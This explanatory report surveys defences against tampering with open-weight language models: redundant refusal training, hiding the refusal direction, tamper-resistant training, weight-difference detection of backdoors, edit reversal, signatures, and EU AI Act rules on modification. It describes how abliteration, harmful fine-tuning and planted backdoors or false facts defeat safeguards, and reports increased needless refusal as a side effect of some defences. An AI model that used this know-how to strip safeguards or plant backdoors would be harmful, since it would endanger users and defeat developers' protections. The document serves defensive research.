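An attacker who can replace all of a model's weights doesn't need to know where its capabilities are located, so no arrangement of the model's internals will prevent the attack. Developers have more options against smaller changes. They can train a model so that refusal depends on many components and disabling a few isn't enough to disable it. They can remove a dangerous capability before release, so that the model can do less harm if refusal fails. Or they can help users check whether somebody has changed the weights.

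### Training refusal to survive damage

Ordinary safety training rewards a model for refusing, regardless of which parts of the network produce the refusal. In the earlier example of redundancy, the output max(*a*, *b*) survived the loss of *a* because *b* could replace it. Redundant safety training tries to create such backups by disabling *a* during training.

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, do this with neurons. Their method, distributed safety alignment (DSA), starts with an attribution score:

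score = average of max(0, −h × ∂L/∂h)

Here h is the neuron's activation and L measures how unlikely the model is to refuse. The score estimates how much L would rise if h were set to zero. If h is 2 and the gradient is −0.3, the score is 0.6. If the gradient is +0.3, setting h to zero should make refusal more likely, so the score is 0.

DSA switches off the highest-scoring neurons, 8,000 by default, throughout the training that follows. At each step it also switches off a random 15% of the others, which stops refusal from concentrating in another small group. With these neurons off, the model has to learn to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. After training, DSA switches every neuron back on, so the finished model needs no more compute to run than before.

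In the harshest test, the team disabled important refusal neurons and counted how many of 313 harmful requests each model answered. Qwen2.5 7B answered 279 before DSA and 9 after. Ordinary extra safety training reduced this only to 245, and SafeNeuron, an earlier method for protecting such neurons, to 183. DSA's advantage over ordinary extra training was smaller in Llama 3.2 3B, where that training cut the number from 176 to 22 and DSA cut it to 7. Scores for science, mathematics and truthfulness held steady or improved, but those tests don't measure whether a model has started to refuse harmless requests.

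Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, build backups out of directions in the activations instead of neurons. Their training repeats three steps, ten times over:

1. Find a direction that the current model needs in order to refuse.
2. Add it to the directions from earlier rounds, and remove all of them from the activations whenever the model processes a harmful request.
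3. Train the model to refuse anyway, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

With Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions at once raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to only 1%. Coalson and Hong also tried a version that removed only the newest direction in each round, so the model could still use directions from earlier rounds during training. Removing all ten from that model raised its rate to 97%. This is good evidence that the full method creates real backups and that training against one direction at a time doesn't.

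An attacker would search the finished model for a new direction, which is a harder test of the defence. Across four models and two search methods, removing that direction led to harmful answers 2.5% of the time, compared with about 75% for the undefended models. The defence did worst on Llama 3 8B with one of the search methods, where the rate was 17%.

Each training step takes about twice as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, whereas two rival methods that search for a new attack at every step take about 11 times as much. General accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in all five of the main models. The larger drawback was needless refusal. On 50 harmless questions that look suspicious, the share answered fell from 98% to 92% for Llama 3 8B, from 100% to 76% for Gemma 2 9B, and from 72% to 46% for Llama 2 7B. The backups also don't block every attack that bypasses refusal.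 When an attacker supplied the opening words of the answer, the trained Llama 3 8B still gave harmful answers more than 80% of the time.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) describes a simpler defence against abliteration, which means editing a model's weights to remove its refusal direction. The defence fine-tunes the model on extended refusals, which spread the refusal signal over many words of the answer. According to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), abliteration then reduced refusals by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% in models without the defence.

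### Making refusal harder to find

Some defences leave refusal where it is and disrupt the search for it. Abliteration finds its target by comparing a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, a study from J.P. Morgan, train the model so that this comparison reveals little. They measure each activation's position along the line between the two averages, and reduce

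separability = (harmful mean − harmless mean)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)

Suppose the means are 5 and 1 and both variances are 2. The separability is 16/4, or 4. If training moves the means to 3.2 and 2.8, it falls to 0.16/4, or 0.04. Separability could also fall because the model lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, so the training penalises any departure from the original model's refusals and its answers to harmless requests. The model then has to represent the distinction in a form that no single direction captures.

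The team compared INSEP with six earlier defences on eight models, under four kinds of abliteration and one attack that supplies the opening words of the model's answer. Their overall score is

(1 − harm) × lowest of (coherence, directness, 1 − needless refusal) × share of MMLU score kept

Directness is the share of responses that answer the question. For INSEP on Qwen2.5 7B, average harm was 0.075, the lowest of the three quality measures was 0.936, and MMLU accuracy didn't fall. The combined score was therefore (1 − 0.075) × 0.936, or about 0.87, compared with 0.47 for the undefended model.

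Multiplying the terms matters because a broken model can look safe. One earlier defence cut harm on Llama 3.2 1B to 0.003, but the defended model refused 86% of harmless requests. Each of the six earlier defences scored lower than no defence on at least one of the eight models. Averaged over all eight models, INSEP scored 0.80, the best earlier defence 0.56 and no defence 0.47.

One of the six was AMRA, introduced in Truong's *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026) and designed to disguise the refusal signal. It replaces the activations that trigger refusal with random stand-ins and adjusts later weights to recognise them. Truong reported that AMRA improved refusal after abliteration by 2.16 points on Llama 3 8B and by 14.70 on Gemma 2 9B, but damaged Gemma's other abilities more than Llama's. Brugere and colleagues found that AMRA reduced harm on Qwen2.5 7B about as much as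 INSEP did, but only 54% of the model's responses were coherent.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) describes a defence that edits a finished model without retraining it. Brugere and colleagues explain that it plants a strong false signal, so that the attacker removes this decoy and leaves refusal in place. The defence came out too late for their comparison, which also didn't include DSA or fail-closed alignment. Nobody has yet compared defences that spread refusal with defences that hide it on the same models.

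Hiding has the weaker foundation of the two because it depends on how the attacker searches. Most of the attacks in the INSEP study estimated the direction from prompts that largely overlapped with INSEP's training data. The study didn't test attackers who refine the direction on the defended model or fine-tune that model.

### Simulating attacks during training

Fine-tuning is the harder problem, since it can disable refusal without locating anything. Tamper-resistant training tries to prepare a model for it by running the attack in advance. The best-known example is TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. The developer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for a limited number of steps, and measures how harmful it has become. The developer then adjusts the original so that the next copy will resist better, discards the copy and starts again. Zloczower, Lenga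 and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, write the general form as

loss = L_align(θ) + λ × R(θ′)

where θ is the model's weights, θ′ is the weights after the simulated attack, L_align keeps the original safe and useful, and R penalises whatever the developer doesn't want to see after the attack.

Suppose two versions of the homework helper both withhold full solutions. After ten steps of simulated tampering, one gives full solutions to 90% of questions and the other to 20%. Ordinary training rates the two versions equally because it evaluates the model only before the attack. If R is the share of questions that get full solutions and λ is 1, tamper-resistant training adds 0.9 to the first version's loss and 0.2 to the second's.

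The main weakness is that the developer has to choose which length and kind of attack to defend against before release, and the attacker can then choose a different one. Later tests have gone badly. In Che and colleagues' tests, TAR made the model more resistant but its text less fluent. Zloczower and colleagues describe an earlier re-test in which changing the random seed, the training software or the data was enough to overturn the original conclusions about TAR and a related defence. The hardened models that Hossain and colleagues broke in TamperBench included one trained with TAR. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review that found a large gap between claims and re-tests. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers put the state of the art at several hundred.

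Zloczower and colleagues then tested defences against attackers who train for longer. They surveyed 15 defences against harmful fine-tuning and tried six, though not TAR, on four models at three learning rates. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end of the attack than at release, by an average of 0.372 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. With Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models ended within 0.013 of the undefended one.

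A defence can still be useful if harm increases, because slowing an attack makes it require more resources. Exceptions included one defence that kept harm low on the model Zephyr 7B throughout the attack, and some other runs in which harm rose only as the model lost its general abilities. But these attacks used ordinary fine-tuning that was not adapted to the defence, so the results probably overstate how well the defences work.

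Tamper-resistant training, such as TAR, is dual-use because it protects whatever behaviour the trainer chooses. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes using TAR, for research, to make a model keep hiding an ability even after others fine-tune it. Someone who plants a backdoor might use the same technique to make it survive fine-tuning.

Developers could at least test their own models against fine-tuning attacks before publishing them, but few seem to do so. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identified only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

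### Removing what refusal protects

Spreading refusal protects a barrier, but continued fine-tuning has weakened most of the barriers that researchers have tested. If the knowledge behind the barrier is removed, an attacker has to teach the model the subject instead of switching off a behaviour. Data filtering and removable modules, described earlier, both aim to remove that knowledge, which makes a located refusal mechanism much less useful to an attacker.

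Removal suits narrow, specialised knowledge such as virology, but it does not help when the harm comes from abilities the model needs for ordinary work. A model that can write a persuasive letter can also write a persuasive scam, and only refusal prevents the scam. For such abilities, building redundancy into refusal is worthwhile even if fine-tuning can defeat it, because it also helps against clever prompts and small edits.

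### Comparing a model with its original

Checking makes no attempt to prevent tampering. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, developed a method for finding out what fine-tuning has added to a model without seeing the training data. It has four steps:

1. Subtract the original weights from the new ones. For each matrix, ΔW = W_new − W_original.
2. Split ΔW into simple column-times-row patterns and rank them by strength: ΔW = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ. The columns uᵢ, called singular vectors, are the directions in which the change pushes the layer's output.
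3. Keep the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices per layer, one in the attention block and one in the MLP block.
4. While the model runs, measure the cosine similarity between each token's activations and each direction. Record the highest and lowest values so far, and flag any input that falls outside that range.

Suppose someone changes a two-by-two matrix from [[1, 0], [0, 1]] to [[1, 0.3], [0, 1.4]]. The difference, [[0, 0.3], [0, 0.4]], is a single pattern of strength 0.5 that pushes the output along u = (0.6, 0.8) whenever the second input number is nonzero. On ordinary homework questions, the similarity between the activations and u might stay between −0.2 and 0.3. If a question containing "marmalade" gives 0.9, the method flags it, even though nobody specified which word to look for.

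Zhong and Raghunathan tested backdoored models that stop refusing when a trigger appears, and unlearned models, where they aimed to detect questions about the unlearned subject. The table shows the share of cases flagged by the time the model finished its answer.

| What somebody had done to the model | Relevant inputs flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor added with LoRA, five trigger types | 67–100% | 0.2–0.4% |
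| Backdoor added by full fine-tuning, three trigger types | 56–99% | 1.0% |
| Backdoor added through corrupted reward training | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearning, three methods | 36–95% | 0.7–1.8% |

RMU had the lowest rate of the three unlearning methods. The false-alarm rates are low for research but would cause problems for a busy service. If ten requests in 100,000 contain a trigger, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate flags about 1,000 harmless requests along with those ten. The false-alarm rate should fall over time, because the normal range widens as the method processes more text. With t directions and n inputs, the expected rate is at most about 2t/n, since in each direction a new input has a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum and the same chance of setting a new minimum. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this upper bound falls to 1% only after 256,000 inputs.

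A flagged input also widens the range, so the same trigger may pass unnoticed the next time unless somebody acts on the first alarm. Triggers that are already common in ordinary text cause a similar problem. The lowest LoRA result came from a model whose triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", and detection improved when the researchers chose other words.

The method needs the original weights. Zhong and Raghunathan tried analysing the new weights alone, and detection ranged from perfect in some models to little better than chance in others. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the method could evade it, but the evasion they describe would leave a suspiciously large difference from the original weights.

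The method can also be used to audit a model when the original is available for comparison. The researchers ran ordinary conversations through instruct versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama and read those that produced the most extreme values. In OLMo, many of these conversations involved marketing plans or prompts for image generators, and the researchers confirmed that its public training data included such material. Such an audit can find a backdoor only if the trigger happens to appear in the conversations.

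This defence is also a localization tool. Zhong and Raghunathan report that the directions it finds can partly restore knowledge that RMU suppressed, and they call their technique dual-use.

### Finding and undoing edited facts

Somebody who downloads an altered model may not have the original. In their work on tracing edits, Youssef and colleagues could usually name the answer that a ROME edit had planted from the edited matrix alone. They also tried to undo the edit, using the fact that ROME's added pattern tends to be among the strongest in the matrix. They rebuilt the matrix without its k strongest patterns:

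repaired W = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ, for i > k

If the edit dominates those patterns, this removes the edit and leaves most of the original matrix. The team counted an answer as restored if its first token matched the original model's. The table gives the results for the best k in each case.

| Edit | Model | Patterns removed per matrix | Original answer restored | Planted answer still given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
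| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 54 | 74.8% | 1.8% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 33 | 54.9% | 6.1% |

Removing the planted answer was generally easier than recovering the old one. After one ROME edit, Qwen2.5 attributed the BMW 5 Series to Nissan, and it still did so after the repair. The best k also varied widely, and the team found it by checking against the original model's answers, which a user without that model couldn't do. The repair did little visible harm, though, and Llama 3 did about as well on six language tests after it as before.

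The method works least well on AlphaEdit, which is designed to preserve existing knowledge. Tracing identified the planted answer in fewer than 3% of cases. Reversal restored 64% of the original answers in Llama 3 8B, but only after the team had removed 2,162 patterns from each edited matrix, more than half of them. AlphaEdit doesn't make the new fact as dominant as ROME does, which leaves less for a detector to find. An improvement that helps developers make cleaner corrections has therefore also made planted facts harder to trace.

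A user must also work out whether anyone has edited the model. Youssef and colleagues suggest removing between zero and 15 of the strongest patterns and counting how many different continuations the model gives to unrelated text. For GPT-J, the average was 1.37 with the original matrix and 2.46 with an edited one. For Llama 3, the gap was smaller, 1.36 against 1.84. To apply this test to a single suspicious model, a user would need to know what number is normal for it.

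### What hashes and signatures prove

A cryptographic hash is a much simpler way to check whether a copy is exact. It is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same value. If a developer publishes the hash of a model file, anyone can compute the hash of a downloaded copy and compare the two. A match shows that the files are identical.

The published hash is only as trustworthy as the page it appears on, since someone who replaces the model might replace the hash too. To address this, the developer can sign the hash with a secret key, creating a digital signature that anyone can verify with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed this file and that it has not changed since.

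Neither check shows that the model is safe. If an insider plants a backdoor before the developer signs the file, the signature covers the backdoor too. A malicious redistributor can also sign an altered model with their own key. That signature will be valid, but it only lets users identify who is responsible if they know whose key it is.

A hash of the stored file does not cover the copy in a computer's memory, so flipping bits in the loaded weights leaves the hash unchanged. A company that hosts a model could periodically recompute the hash from the loaded weights. This would reveal the change, but it might happen too late to prevent harm.

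Many redistributed models are meant to differ from the original, which makes them harder to verify. Fine-tuning a model, or compressing it to fit on a smaller computer, changes its hash, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the change was honest. Youssef and colleagues point out that sharing platforms don't check whether an "improved" model results from the data, procedure and settings its uploader claims. A signed record of the starting model and each later change would make such claims easier to investigate, but it would still record only what people claim to have done. Repeating the training might not confirm the claims either, because small numerical differences between computers can produce slightly different weights.

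### Who the checks protect

A defender who has the original weights can detect tampering by comparing them with the suspect model's weights, which reveals every weight that changed, however slightly. A compact edit is easier to examine than a diffuse one because it shows the defender where to look. The comparison doesn't directly show whether a change is harmful. If an attacker plants a false fact and then fine-tunes the whole model, the edit is mixed in with billions of harmless differences.

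Users of a redistributed model can sometimes get the same advantage by downloading the model it was derived from, but only if that model is public and the redistributor has named it correctly. Otherwise they have to rely on the redistributed model's behaviour and on the sort of traces that AlphaEdit mostly avoids leaving. People who use a model through a website can't inspect any weights, so they have to trust the company that hosts it.

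These checks all protect people who want to know whether a model has been changed. Someone who strips the refusals from a downloaded model for private use already knows the weights are different and can ignore the signature.

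## What researchers and developers should publish

Researchers and developers can also affect the risk earlier, when they choose what to publish. A single study that locates a capability in a model's weights can lead to several kinds of release, and some help an attacker far more than others.

| Release | Benefit to a defender | Benefit to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A general attribution method | A way to examine any model, including unreleased ones | An idea to turn into a program, and then a search to run |
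| Code for the method | A quick way to repeat and check the results | The same search, with less skill and time |
| Locations in a named model | Components to monitor, protect or test again | A target in that model, without a search |
| An altered model | A real case for testing detectors and defences | A finished product |
| Checkpoints from before and after safety training or unlearning | A record of exactly what the training changed | The old weights, to use as they are or to copy back |

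Ordinary users can misuse an altered model directly, while a paper about attribution helps only people who can write a working program from it and use that program to make a useful change to the weights.

Withholding one of these releases may achieve little if the others are public. Arora and colleagues published both their method and its code, and anyone can download the two Llama checkpoints they compared, so withholding the list of weights involved in refusal would only make an attacker repeat the search. Other researchers may also find the same locations independently. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found two attention heads that ranked highly for subtraction, addition and a task involving months, and an earlier study had already identified the same heads. A published location can also reveal something about tasks that its finders weren't studying.

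Researchers can choose how precisely to report a location. For example, the finding that refusal weights are most common in the second quarter of the layers is interesting to other scientists but almost useless to someone who has to pick individual weights.

### The case for openness

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that refusal in each of 13 open chat models depended on one direction in the activations. Its ethics statement acknowledges that the work "marginally lowers the bar" for removing safeguards, but argues that it doesn't substantially change the risk of releasing open models, because people could already remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. Arditi and colleagues also want researchers and policymakers to know how fragile current safeguards are.

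The argument from fine-tuning has held up well for refusals, but it is weaker for planted facts and doesn't apply to an attacker who can flip only a few bits. An ethics statement that covers only people who download a model can therefore leave out the people the method helps most.

Arditi and colleagues also warn that misuse could become a significant risk as models grow more capable. Greater capability doesn't by itself increase a method's marginal uplift, because fine-tuning a more capable model is more dangerous too. But each additional successful misuse would do more harm, so a small uplift that seems acceptable for today's models might not be for much stronger ones.

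Publishing also helps auditors. The UK AI Security Institute considers full-access audits one of the two most important ways to manage the risk of open-weight models, along with careful selection of training data. With the weights and good tools, an auditor can change a model's weights before release and measure what it then does, which is impossible for an auditor who can only send prompts. Arora and colleagues justify their refusal experiment this way.

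Attribution also helped explain why unlearning fails, and the explanation led to a better method. If the researchers had not published that explanation, other developers might have kept using the weaker methods.

Sharkey and colleagues suggest that interpretability might also help regulators anticipate dangerous capabilities and, more speculatively, check whether companies are following the law. But a regulator would have little reason to trust a tool that only the regulated company had tested.

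Secrecy about defences also makes it harder for other developers to copy them and for outsiders to work out which attacks they would fail to stop. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, OpenAI's gpt-oss models are substantially harder to fine-tune than comparable open-weight models, but OpenAI hasn't fully disclosed how it trained them.

### The case for restraint

People who publish a method can't control how others improve it. Youssef and colleagues point out that existing editing code needs only minor changes to run on more capable models. They suggest that ROME has been repaired more completely than it has, but a tool's current weaknesses are a poor reason to think that publishing it will stay safe.

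Publication is also hard to reverse. The UK AI Security Institute notes that developers can't roll back an open-weight release, although they can slow its spread by halting downloads and make it obsolete by offering something better. A list of locations is even harder to withdraw than a model because it may be only a few lines of text. But the list describes particular weights, so it becomes less useful as people move to other models. Fine-tuning can also change which components a task depends on, so the list may become less accurate even for fine-tuned versions of the same model.

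The baseline for marginal uplift could also change. Suppose, for illustration, that fine-tuning removes a safeguard in 90% of attempts and a located edit does so in 95%, so knowing the location adds five percentage points. If a new defence cuts these rates to 20% and 70%, the located edit becomes less reliable, but knowing the location now adds 50 points. The gpt-oss example is one reason to think progress against fine-tuning is plausible. Another is the UK AI Security Institute's report that filtering harmful texts out of training data can be over ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training.

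The dual-use risk is mainly a reason for caution about publishing methods and code. An old list of locations describes an old model, which people can still alter by fine-tuning. An attacker who wants to alter a new, better-defended model has to search that model, which a general method makes possible. Unfortunately, a general method is also what auditors need most. The risk doesn't apply to knowledge that the developer filtered out of the training data, because the model doesn't contain it.

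Researchers who publish work on model internals worry about risks besides tampering. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, warns of dual use and discusses discoveries that might speed up the development of powerful AI. Sharkey and colleagues briefly caution against misuse and false assurance. Published locations could lead to false assurance if a developer protects the weights that a paper identifies and concludes that the model is safe, even though fine-tuning can create a different route around refusal.

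Youssef and colleagues make one of the strongest cases that model editing is dangerous, yet they don't ask researchers to stop publishing editing methods. They want research on detecting and reversing edits, and independent checks on whether an uploaded model came from the training its uploader describes. They also propose that hosting sites give badges to publishers who voluntarily declare their edits. A malicious publisher could lie, so the badges would have limited use without the checks.

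They also propose a model that anyone can run but that only the holder of a private key can edit without damaging its general abilities. They accept that this would be difficult to build. If it worked, researchers could publish editing methods with much less concern about how others might use them on protected models.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends weighing possible harm and working with the developer before publishing an analysis of safety-critical behaviour, but it rejects dual use as a reason to restrict the research. Notifying the developer in advance works best for a closed model, because the developer can repair the only version people use. The developer of an open-weight model can fix the next release, but not the copies people have already downloaded. A long delay before publication therefore makes more sense if a safer release is on the way.

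### Publishing an unlearning method with both models

Suppose a team develops a method for removing knowledge of hazardous biology from a model and wants to publish the method, the original model and the unlearned one. With both models, other researchers could see which weights changed, compare how quickly each model learns the subject, and judge how much of the original capability an attack restores.

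An attacker who wants the knowledge can ignore the unlearned model and download the original. In the homework example, the developer would already have given the brother a model that knows the novel, so he wouldn't have to change any weights, and attribution wouldn't improve his chances.

Publishing a base model alongside its safety-trained version lets an attacker combine the base model's tendency to comply with harmful requests with the safety-trained version's competence. Combining an original model with its unlearned version is usually less useful, because the original already has both the hazardous knowledge and the general competence. That might change if the developer kept training the unlearned version until it was clearly better than the original, since someone could then try to copy the missing knowledge back into it.

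Whether a team should release an unlearned model depends mostly on whether the original model is already public. If it is, the case for releasing the unlearned version is strong, because that version adds almost no access to the hazardous knowledge and lets outsiders test whether the removal worked. An attacker could use the two models to practise undoing the same method in other models, but anyone who has the method and a public model can produce a similar pair.

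If the original model is private, publishing it would defeat the purpose of the removal. The team could publish the method and the unlearned model, and let selected auditors test the original on the team's own computers. For everyone else, it could use the method to remove knowledge of a harmless subject, such as the lives of invented people, and publish both versions of that model. This wouldn't prove that the method works on biology, but it would let other researchers look for general flaws. The team could still publish the original later if the risk turned out to be low, but it couldn't take back an early release.

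Verifying people before they download the original would be less secure than keeping it on the team's computers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow user verification for models with a free and open-source licence, provided that it doesn't unfairly discriminate. But such a licence must also let recipients redistribute the model, so any verified user could legally pass it to people the team had never checked.

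### How EU law treats small modifications

These guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Under the Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is usually whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market. Providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

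The Act doesn't specify when someone who changes another company's model becomes a provider. The European Commission applies this status only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. Its indicative test is

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

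Modifiers who can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took to train should use a third of 10²⁵ operations if the model is in the systemic-risk class, and a third of 10²³ otherwise.

Tampering can require far less computation than these thresholds. Suppose a model with eight billion weights was trained on 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each token, which gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations and a threshold of 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the model once on 50 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, or one hundred-millionth of the threshold. The UK AI Security Institute reports that dozens of examples can be enough to undo safety fine-tuning.

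The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could in principle decide that such a change was significant even though it used little compute. In practice, it seems likely to count fewer changes as significant. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. The guidelines also explicitly allow exceptions to the compute test for whether a model counts as general-purpose, but not to the test for modifications.

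Most modifiers who passed the threshold would have to document only their own changes and the data they used, and those who released the result under a free and open-source licence could be exempt from some of that documentation. The duties are much heavier for models with systemic risk, whose modifiers would have to notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. None of these duties apply to someone who alters a model purely for private use, because they don't put it on the market.

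The Commission set the threshold high partly because it thinks an original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would affect systemic risk. This seems to leave the risks of smaller changes to the original provider, who can foresee that people will remove refusals. But only providers of models with systemic risk have to assess such risks. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and the model in the example took less than a tenth of that. Unless the Commission designated it individually, neither its developer nor the person who altered it would have to assess the risk of tampering.

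Other parts of the Act may still apply. Youssef and colleagues point to Article 15, which requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those banks use to judge loan applications, to take measures against malicious alteration. It doesn't require a person who uploads an altered model to declare the change.

The one-third test does not appear to have changed. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's summary, describes targeted amendments that simplify some requirements and give companies more time to meet others. Another firm, Mayer Brown (2026), dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to 18 July 2026, but this is probably a misprint rather than a new version, since the Commission's document is dated 18 July 2025. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission expects to revise them as technology develops. Since 2 August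 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers with fines.

Lowering the compute threshold would be a poor way to cover tampering. Fine-tuning a model on a company's own documents can easily take more compute than removing the model's refusals, and a ROME edit may take less than either. A threshold low enough to cover the edit would also cover nearly everyone who customises a model for honest reasons. A rule aimed at tampering would have to be based on how the model's behaviour changed, which is harder to measure than compute.
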